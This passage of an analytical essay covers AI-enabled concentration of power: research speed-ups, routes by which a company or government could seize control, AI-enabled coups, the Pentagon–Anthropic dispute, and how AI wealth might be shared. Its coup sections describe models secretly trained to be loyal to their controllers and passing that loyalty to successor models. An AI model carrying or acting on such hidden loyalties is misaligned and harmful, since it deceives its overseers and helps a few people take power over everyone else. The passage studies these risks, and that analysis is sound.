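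Computing power sets another limit, because a company usually has to test a training method by training a model with it. Suppose AI gives a company the equivalent of 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If researchers can't replace chips at all, research goes no faster. If the two contribute equally and can partly replace each other, research might go 10 times as fast (the square root of 100). In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading developers to estimate how easily researchers and computing power replace each other. One method suggested that they do so easily, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, suggested that they hardly do.

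A shortage of chips would slow the leader and give rivals with big data centres more time to respond. It would also make an intelligence explosion harder to hide, since a company can conceal a training method much more easily than a new power station.

### Why the public gap hasn't widened

If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it would now be ahead by what used to be a year's progress. No such lead is visible. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week after Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and matched it on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *AI #195* (2026), an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried both models on its own work, neither met its standard for an employee.

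Perhaps the other companies are speeding up too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this was happening across the industry. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes him to argue that people should ignore company warnings about risk, because the same executives have issued them since 2023 while releasing ever stronger models. But METR's data support part of what Amodei says. When its researchers included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. They suggested this may be lower than Anthropic's 1.9 because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

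Google is a partial exception. In its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch cites, Google reports that the model had reached neither of its danger thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. Yet Google returned to the top three with this model. Either Google can keep up without much help from AI, or its thresholds are higher than Anthropic's.

The gap between the leading companies could also be larger among their unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the speed-up is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's internal models, and that from public models alone one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its earlier pace. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that the companies can run their own models with vastly more computing power than customers use. But OpenAI has unreleased models too. The public rankings therefore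 show only that no company has a large lead among the models it sells.

### From better AI to control

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a large enough lead could turn into power. As AI gets better at finding flaws in software, committing fraud, spreading propaganda and guiding drones, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. While several companies have equally good models, a government can use one company's model to guard against another's. But if a company a few months ahead goes through an intelligence explosion, its AI might soon outclass any other AI available for defence. If that company were Anthropic, Cotra writes, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

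The company could sell this AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would come to depend on it. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company could instead keep the AI to itself and use the AI's enormous research capacity to develop weapons that threaten the US military. This is one reason Cotra wants to require companies to sell any model they use internally.

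Cotra acknowledges that much of this depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the pace has roughly doubled, which isn't enough to produce the overwhelming gap she describes. Her argument also depends on the government waiting. Officials who saw the danger early could send police to the company's offices or cut off its electricity, and better software wouldn't stop them. But they would have to know what the company had and act before they needed its AI for their own defence.

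In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe more ways a few people could take control of a country. They think leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. They also identify three factors that would make a coup easier.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, delay or strike. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their consent. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about armed forces, where fear of falling behind an enemy could lead a government to use autonomous weapons before it had proper safeguards.

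Someone who controls an AI's training might make it secretly loyal to them while it appears to obey the law. Because AI systems help to build their successors, one generation could pass this loyalty on to the next. Leaders of AI projects are in the best position to instill such a loyalty, particularly if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed.

A small group could keep exclusive access to AI that was better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step until a coup was feasible.

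Hidden loyalties work only if nobody finds them. Secrecy also helps with exclusive access, since other groups are less likely to demand a share of something they don't know exists. A head of state with an openly loyal robot army could stage a coup without secrecy. So the industry's habit of hiding its methods increases the danger from companies more than the danger from presidents.

80,000 Hours points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Davidson and his colleagues would reply that this is partly because a coup needs many willing people, and that AI could reduce that need. Nobody can test their reply yet, since no army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI.

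In *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a summary of the research, Davidson suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the country with the best AI first. 80,000 Hours expects that the path from there to global control could be long, because even the most powerful government doesn't make all the world's important decisions.

### Money and information

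A company might also gain power without breaking any law. 80,000 Hours describes how an AI company could become rich enough to influence governments or get around them. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, officials would have a strong reason to please those companies and less reason to please citizens whose work the economy no longer needed. Elections would continue, but AI might change the economy too quickly for a vote every few years to make much difference.

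No AI company is close to this yet. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns even 1 percent of the world's income. Anthropic's revenue of about $67 billion a year is less than 0.06 percent of a world economy of around $120 trillion, and would have to double more than four times to reach 1 percent. Even these figures overstate its share, because much of a company's revenue goes to suppliers. Still, Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that it could reach 1 percent in a few years, if customers keep buying and rivals don't take the profit away.

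Controlling information could help such a company keep its power. People increasingly ask AI for news and advice, so whoever trains the most popular models can influence what millions of people believe. Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, told the site's podcast that people might lose track of what was happening, either because events moved too fast or because someone deliberately interfered with what they learned.

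In Hadshar's account, these routes feed each other. Wealth buys political influence, which protects wealth, and people who don't understand what is going on can't organise against either. But the same technology could spread power. If competition stays strong, most people will be able to use very good AI, which they could use to examine official documents or check a company's claims. Powerful people who would lose out also have good reason to resist, and a company that wanted to rule would have to overcome other companies, banks, generals and politicians as well as the public.

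### How likely a takeover by a company is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts numbers on these routes. The post, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter in late November, gives a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. In most of these cases the people include a head of government. The two most likely routes are that a dictatorship overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. The routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent.

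Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold would halve the estimates, to about 12 and 4 percent, and then add any risk from futures where either assumption fails. The second assumption rules out the possibility that AI systems take control for themselves.

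The numbers are guesses, and nonplus presents them that way. They combine gut feelings about the totals with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. They also come from the same small circle as much of the theory, since Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also published their work through Forethought. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

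Even so, there is a clear argument for the gap between 23 and 8 percent, since a company has to get past its own government first. But the 8 percent understates how much companies matter, because it leaves out every case where a company helps a politician take power. A president who wanted to use AI against his opponents would find it much easier with help from a developer that had a large, hidden lead.

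### Governments as obstacle and danger

An AI company's data centres, staff and bank accounts are all in countries whose governments can send police to them. Governments can also act quickly. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before what would have been the largest stock offering ever. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech.

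But companies have sometimes gained the power of states. The East India Company, which had shareholders in London and its own army in Asia, ruled much of India by the early nineteenth century, partly because news took months to reach Parliament by ship. Parliament gradually tightened its control and took over the company's territories in 1858, after a large rebellion, though most Indians had no say in who ruled them before or after the change.

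A government can stop a company only if it knows what the company is doing, and AI developers hide a great deal. Anthropic chose to give METR access and decided what METR could publish. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full report. Officials who rely on a company's AI for advice and security would also find it harder to act against that company, even if they knew they should.

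When a government takes control, most people may be no better protected. A state has an army, courts and prisons, and it can classify whatever it wants to hide. Few organisations in its territory can stop it, whereas a company is always subject to the state. A reader called Linch replied to Cotra's article that he thought a full or partial government takeover of the AI companies was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide which goals the most powerful AI was trained to pursue. Elections and independent courts limit what a democratic government can do with such power, but only as long as officials respect them.

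### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest thing to a real contest between a state and a frontier developer began over how the US military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work.

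On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

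The government's security argument resembles the worry about hidden loyalties. An army that depends on AI has to trust the developer, which could change the model's behaviour against the army's wishes. A general would understandably dislike that arrangement even without believing that Anthropic had such a plan.

But the limits that Anthropic asked for would have restrained the state. Davidson and his colleagues fear what a head of state could do with tools such as mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, and Anthropic was trying to withhold these. If it had won, important limits on military power would have depended on the judgement of its unelected managers, but because it lost, they were left to officials who wanted no limits from suppliers and to whatever laws Congress has passed.

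The dispute also suggests that a small lead gives a company little power over the government. The Pentagon could fall out with Anthropic because OpenAI and Google sell models that are nearly as good. It would have had much more trouble if Claude had been the only AI able to protect its networks. The government's power was also limited, since one court ruled against it and the designation did not prevent Anthropic's record stock listing in November.

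### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the opinions of a much larger and more varied group, 272 AI experts from many countries. The researchers surveyed them in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous answers, and could revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those in their own field.

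One of the risks was "power centralization", which the researchers defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those with powerful AI, and so increasing inequality. If organisations and governments took no new measures specific to AI, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this by late 2030 at 18 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 percent). With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 11 percent. All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most, and 23.5 percent included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, by 26.8 percent.

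| | nonplus | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who estimated** | One author | Experts in the field, out of a panel of 272 |
| **Outcome** | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Catastrophic harm from concentrated power and resources by late 2030 |
| **Assumptions** | Superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers | No new measures specific to AI |
| **Estimate** | About 23%, of which about 8% through company leaders alone | 18%, or 11% with practical measures |

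The two main estimates look similar but describe very different events. The experts' definition of a catastrophe includes anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than a tenth of Anthropic's value when it listed its shares, and it wouldn't put anyone in control of the world. The researchers warn that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

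The experts judged ordinary AI users to be extremely vulnerable to power centralization. They held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for preventing most of the 24 risks. That leaves the public dependent on the two groups with the most to gain from concentrated power. One expert thought the problem would be hard to solve because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

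That remark and the definition the experts had to use are both about benefits as much as power. An expert could therefore have given this risk a high rating because they expected AI's owners to become immensely rich, even if they didn't expect anyone to seize a government or disrupt elections.

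## How the wealth from advanced AI would be divided

An AI company could make its owners immensely rich without seizing a government or breaking a law. Step 5 of the argument is that profit-seeking owners won't share enough of that wealth. How much they would need to share depends on what everyone else could still earn by working.

### Wages and income from capital

A country's income goes partly to people who work and partly to people who own capital, such as companies, machines, buildings and land. Economists call the workers' part the labour share. In the United States it has stayed around 60 percent for over a century, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

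Suppose that advanced AI raises a country's output from 100 to 1,000 while the share paid as wages falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. Total wages fall from 60 to 50, and capital income rises from 40 to 950. Suppose also that of every 100 people, 90 live on wages alone and 10 own all the capital. The last column of the table adds a 10 percent tax on capital income, which raises 95, divided equally among all 100 people.

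| | Before AI | With AI, no tax | With AI and a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 workers together | 60 | 50 | 135.5 |
| 10 owners together | 40 | 950 | 864.5 |
| One owner's income compared with one worker's | 6 times | 171 times | 57 times |

With the tax, workers have more than twice what they had before AI, and a tax of 1.2 percent would have made up for their lost wages. But if the labour share had stayed at 60 percent in the larger economy, they would have earned 600, and matching that would take a tax of 64 percent. A small tax is therefore enough to keep workers as well off as they were before AI, but far too small to give them what they would have earned at the old labour share. Workers may never have been able to keep that share, though, because output might grow tenfold only if machines take over most of the work.

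In the past, machines mostly made workers more valuable. A carpenter with a saw earns more than one without, but a tenth saw is useless to her, so owners who keep buying saws earn less from each one. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily machines replace workers. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and companies respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 77 studies that found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, says most estimates are well below 1.

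The next table shows how much this number matters. It assumes that capital starts with 40 percent of income, the elasticity stays constant, and the owners keep adding machines.

| Elasticity | Capital's share if machines per worker double | Capital's share if they rise 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 84% |

Trammell and Patel expect AI to push the elasticity above 1, because robots that can run and repair other robots are useful without workers. Wages could still rise even if labour's share of income fell. If output grew from 100 to 1,000, a labour share of 16 percent would give workers 160, up from the 60 they started with. Total wages would fall only if the labour share dropped below 6 percent, which is likely only if machines can do almost every job.

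Wages might also rise for years before they fall. In a workshop, for example, each chair might take one hour of cutting and one hour of assembly. If a machine takes over the cutting at almost no cost, each worker can finish twice as many chairs, and employers who compete for workers may double their pay. If a machine can later assemble chairs for $1 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than that. Output rises again, but wages collapse. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar path for the whole economy, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Rising pay in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that pay won't fall later.

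### Market power and cheap machine labour

Wages could collapse even if many companies build AI. Suppose a person earns $20 an hour and an AI system that does the same work costs $1 an hour to run. A single developer can charge $19 an hour, which saves the employer $1 and earns the developer $18 on each hour it sells. People can keep their jobs by accepting $19 too. If many developers compete perfectly, the price falls to $1, and employers won't pay a person more than that for the same work.

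A monopoly would thus protect these workers' wages better than competition would, but competition would lower the prices they pay. If AI labour produced everything they bought, prices might fall as far as wages and leave them no worse off. But rent depends partly on the price of land, and data centres would compete with households for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could struggle to afford necessities even while the economy produced more goods than ever.

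Only the $18 profit comes from having so few AI developers. Adding more developers, as some critics want, would address that profit but not the fall in wages. Once competition has removed the profit, the gains go to customers and to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chips, power stations and land.

Those owners are a small group too. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and in 2022 about 42 percent held no shares. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help produce or run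 AI. If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would probably be at least as unequal as wealth is now.

### How much innovators usually keep

Inventors seem to have rarely kept most of the value they created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7 percent at first, then lost roughly a fifth of that profit each year as rivals copied them.

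Suppose an invention is worth 100 a year to society, and its inventor earns 7 percent of that in the first year, 5.6 percent in the second and 4.5 percent in the third. If the share keeps falling at that rate, after 16 years the inventor has kept about 34 of the 1,600 in value, or about 2 percent. Nearly all the rest reaches other people, mostly as lower prices. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction of the value.

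AI companies might keep more if they can hide their methods and stay ahead. If an inventor's profit shrank by a twentieth each year instead of a fifth, the inventor would keep about 5 percent over the same 16 years. But with three companies about a month apart in late 2026, AI profits could just as well shrink faster than usual.

If AI doubled a world economy of $120 trillion, even 2 percent of the gain would be $2.4 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned.

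Nordhaus's result is good evidence against the fear that a few developers will take most of the gains as profit. It is much less reassuring about wages. Americans in his period benefited from cheaper goods because most households had wages, but someone who has lost her income gains little when televisions get cheaper. He also measured only what innovators kept, so part of the other 98 percent may go to people who own land or other capital.

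### Governments that no longer need workers

A tax on capital could replace lost wages, but only if the people in power want to collect it and pay it out. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that they would. In their view, governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people produce taxes and profits or can threaten a ruler's hold on power. Governments fund schools to raise future tax revenue, and companies offer good pay to attract the staff they need. If AI does the work, neither gets a financial return on that spending.

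They expect companies to stop hiring beginners, then lay off staff, starting with the most junior. Governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and so resemble "rentier states", countries that live on income from a resource such as oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

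Some oil states have shared their wealth with their people much more than others. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's sultan built public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers who fear a revolt are more likely to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could end that fear.

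Norway has done best. Its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. They acknowledge that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. They also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that fairly democratic countries did not become less democratic after finding oil, though most others did. This is encouraging for the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based, and less so for China. But even Norway needs its citizens to work, so we can't learn from the oil states what happens when a government doesn't.

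Pensioners are a better test of whether voters without jobs can protect their incomes. Rich democracies spend roughly 8 percent of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who no longer work, and politicians rarely dare to cut them. But pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so some of the support for pensions comes from people who still have economic power.

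Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution could weaken democracy. A government that relies on taxes from workers needs their cooperation. If it instead taxes AI companies and hands out the money, citizens depend on a government that no longer needs their cooperation. This can happen without anyone planning it, as long as each company and government chooses AI where it works better than people.

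Trammell and Patel doubt that political power has to follow economic usefulness. They point out that people can gain influence from what they can destroy as well as from what they produce, though they hope this power takes a milder form than the ability to release a virus. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, about timing, to the gradual scenarios, which assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If the loss takes decades, workers could strike and vote for lasting protections while employers still need their labour. That would be much harder if most jobs disappeared within a few years.

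### Inherited capital

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing once machines can do all the work, even if democracy stays intact. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because more capital lowered returns and raised wages, but they think he will be right once production no longer requires workers.

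Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of its income, so its fortune grows by 18 percent a year, while the other reinvests half and grows its fortune by 10 percent. After 30 years the first family is about eight times as rich as the second. Today a descendant of the second family could start a successful company or find a well-paid job. In a fully automated economy, AI would do that work, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

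Rich families may also get better returns because small investors can't easily buy shares in private firms. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trusts that stop heirs from spending the money could make fortunes last longer.

Albrecht, an economist, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. That would require machines to beat people at every task, or capital to keep growing forever without its returns falling too low. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete. A robot that earns 30 percent of its price in a year but loses 25 percent of its value returns only 5 percent, and at about that return, savers may prefer to spend. Capital might then settle at 60 or 70 percent of income, so wages would still matter.

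Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected replies to the essay in *Dos Capital*, questions whether people would still own the machines if machines could outdo them at everything. AI systems might end up owning most of the capital, or whoever controlled them might ignore property law. If he is right, endless family dynasties are less likely, but the outlook for most people is no better.

### A rich but frozen society

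*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, warns mainly that AI that replaces workers will entrench whoever already has power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.) In a reply on his blog, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Scott Alexander summarises the argument as saying that AI would give everyone equally good investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and their relative sizes would never change. On this view, a basic income might let everyone live well, but nobody could work their way up, and people's rank in 500 years might still depend on whether a relative had held shares in OpenAI.

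Trammell and Patel predict widening inequality, not the fixed order this argument implies, because they don't think everyone would save the same proportion or have access to the same investments. If returns did become equal, saving could create new fortunes. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 and investments that grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saved half the payment would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000.

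He gives several other reasons to doubt that society would freeze. Large families might split their fortunes, settlers might leave for other planets, and there might be little left worth buying. He finds it "pretty likely" that governments would step in, because voters who accept rich entrepreneurs today might be less generous towards unemployed people who stay rich forever. This reason is the easiest to test, because the others depend on technology nobody has. But it assumes that voters still control the government, which Drago and Laine doubt.

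Some people think a frozen society would be acceptable if it were rich enough. Mowshowitz writes that he would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and his family never aged. He argues that a very small tax could make everyone rich if a government could enforce it. In the invented economy, a tax of 1.2 percent replaced all the lost wages, which supports his arithmetic.

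Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, have debated whether the rich would give enough without a tax. One noted that 236 billionaires had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate at least half their wealth, and that a single generous donor might be enough. Others replied that promises about imaginary future fortunes are easy to make. One of them mentioned Jeff Bezos, who moved from Washington state to Florida after Washington began to tax large capital gains, although he gave family and work as his reasons.

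Another reader raised a more serious problem than stinginess. If everyone lived on government payments, officials could halve the income of anyone whose opinions they disliked, and people without jobs could not respond by withholding their labor.

### Countries without AI companies

Governments can most easily tax companies, data centres and shareholders within their own borders. If most AI profits arise in the United States, American voters will decide how to spend the tax. A tax that raised $5 trillion a year could pay every American about $14,700, or everyone in the world about $610. For someone who lives on less than $3 a day, $610 would be more than half a year's income, but Americans would have to vote to give up about $14,000 each. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and most have never reached it.

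Goertzel asked who would pay a basic income in the Central African Republic. He worries most about the years between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when much of the world might live by subsistence farming and be unable to afford antibiotics.

Poor countries could also lose their best route out of poverty. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, mainly by importing machines and methods that made their cheap labour more productive. But companies have no reason to move a factory to where wages are low if it needs no workers, so Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end. Minerals wouldn't make up for the loss, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) adds that unemployment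 in rich countries could reduce demand for poor countries' exports.

Cheap AI would still help people in poor countries as users. Anyone with a phone might get good medical advice, and a hospital can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. But patients would still need medicine, and a country has to export something to pay for imports. Governments can tax what foreign companies sell locally, as France does with large technology firms, though this raises little where customers have little to spend.

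### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to share AI profits worldwide without waiting for governments. A company would sign a binding contract, the Windfall Clause, to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. The payments would rise in brackets, like income tax, based on the company's profit as a percentage of world output. For example, if world output were $120 trillion, a company that earned $2.4 trillion would be measured at 2 percent.

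| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$2,400 billion** | **$250.8 billion** |

The company would give away about 10 percent of its profit. Divided equally, that is about $31 a year for each person in the world, which would hardly replace anyone's wages. If the money went only to the 800 million poorest people, each would get about $310.

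A company that signs would contract with "distributors", organisations that receive the money and spend it for the public. As parties to the contract, distributors could sue a company that refused to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues propose small payments well before any windfall, partly so that a company can't later deny that it meant to be bound. They would also count the profits of the whole corporate group, to stop a signer from hiding money in a subsidiary. But the clause binds only companies that sign, and it depends on courts still being able to enforce it against a very powerful company.

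Companies should find the clause easiest to sign when nobody expects a windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues relied on that point to show that American law allows it. Directors can legally promise away profits that will probably never arrive, because the promise costs shareholders little and may improve relations with staff, customers and governments. Such a promise had probably become more expensive by the time investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

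The brackets also limit the clause to remedying concentrated profits. One company that earned 4.5 percent of world output would owe about 0.7 percent of world output. Five companies that earned 0.9 percent each would together owe only 0.04 percent, although their combined profit would be the same. If competition eliminated the profits, no company would owe anything, no matter how far wages had fallen.

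### Foundations, public funds and taxes

The same $2.4 trillion profit allows a rough comparison of the other ways to share it. The amounts for the two shareholders are what they would receive if the company paid all its profit to its owners.

| Way of sharing | Yearly amount | Who decides how to spend it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windfall Clause** | $251 billion | The distributors | The distributors, in court |
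| **Charitable foundation with 26% of the shares** | $624 billion | The foundation's directors | State attorneys general |
| **Public fund with 10% of the shares** | $240 billion | The legislature | Voters |
| **10% tax on profit** | $240 billion | The legislature | Tax authorities |

A charitable foundation with a large stake would collect the most in this example. OpenAI's foundation owns 26 percent of the company following a 2025 restructuring that replaced the old cap on investors' returns. While OpenAI was planning the change, Alexander wrote that capping returns was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be.

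The stake gives the non-profit more than the cap would have in nearly every ordinary future, but the cap would have given it more if the company earned the extreme wealth that worries the critics. Suppose investors had put in $50 billion and could take out at most 100 times that, or $5 trillion. If the company earned $5 trillion over its lifetime, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap and $1.3 trillion from a 26 percent stake. If it earned $100 trillion, the non-profit would get $95 trillion under the cap and $26 trillion from the stake.

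An attorney general can stop a foundation's directors from enriching themselves, but has much less power to make them choose the best causes. The directors could pay for hospitals in one city or a basic income abroad, and the recipients would have no vote on the choice. A foundation can also grow without giving much away. American law requires many foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel think this rule would have little effect if investments returned many times that. The Giving Pledge is only a moral promise, so nobody can enforce it.

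A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for a country's citizens. It can own a small part of many companies without running any of them, so it doesn't require public control of AI development. It can also invest abroad. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and in principle the Central African Republic could hold a stake in Anthropic. But a poor country would have to find the money to buy the shares, ideally before AI made them more expensive.

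Citizens can lose their claim on such a fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Many Alaskans had jobs, and they could still vote their politicians out. People who lived on the dividend alone would need stronger protection, perhaps in a constitution.

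Taxes on capital apply to every company and owner in a country, including those who would never sign a pledge. Trammell and Patel favour a tax whose rate rises with wealth, and especially a tax on large inheritances, because they think people save less for their heirs than for themselves. Mowshowitz points out that if AI cures ageing, the richest people may never leave an inheritance. The economist Tom Holden prefers to tax consumption, because a tax on capital discourages the investment that makes the economy grow. But a billionaire who spent little would owe little tax, and could still use the fortune to buy political influence.

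A land tax would avoid the damage to investment, since nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it. Trammell and Patel like the idea but say the tax could raise no more than natural resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income.

Albrecht warns that taxes on capital can hurt workers, because lower investment leaves them with fewer machines and lower pay. How much this matters depends on the share of income that goes to labour. Suppose a 10 percent tax shrinks the economy by a tenth. In the economy before AI, wages would fall from 60 to 54, and workers' share of the tax revenue would bring their income back only to about 57. In the automated economy, wages would fall from 50 to 45, but workers' share of the revenue would raise their income to 122. A heavy tax on capital could therefore harm workers if it came too early and help them greatly later on. But if the tax is delayed, workers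 may lose the political power to demand it.

Owners can also move their capital to a country that taxes it less. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, the first of which raises its tax. If investments earn 5 percent a year and the investor puts all new money in the second country, it will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade. If they earn 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Drago and Laine expect governments to avoid taxing AI companies heavily for fear of falling behind other countries. Mowshowitz is less worried, because governments can restrict the movement of capital and put pressure on smaller tax havens.

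In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, which shows that governments can cooperate on taxes. Under the agreement, other countries could collect the difference if a company's home country taxed it too lightly. In June 2025 the United States persuaded the rest of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, not to apply those rules to American-owned companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

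## The objection that fewer developers and more secrecy are safer

Splitting one large AI company into ten would probably spread its profits more widely, but it might also make a catastrophe more likely. Each company would have nine close rivals and less time to check its work. People who worry about losing control of AI therefore often prefer a few careful developers that keep their methods secret. If they are right, the concentration in step 1 and the secrecy in step 2 could leave most people better off, even if they lost some income and political voice.

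### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this worry mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

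A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. B gets nothing unless it wins, so it will drop all its precautions for even a small chance of winning, which gives it a score of 0.6. A can match that score with a safety level of 0.3, but would lose if it were any more careful. So A chooses 0.3 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The highest safety level at which A can win equals its lead in capability, so if B's capability had been only 0.1, A could have won with a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would have been 20 percent.

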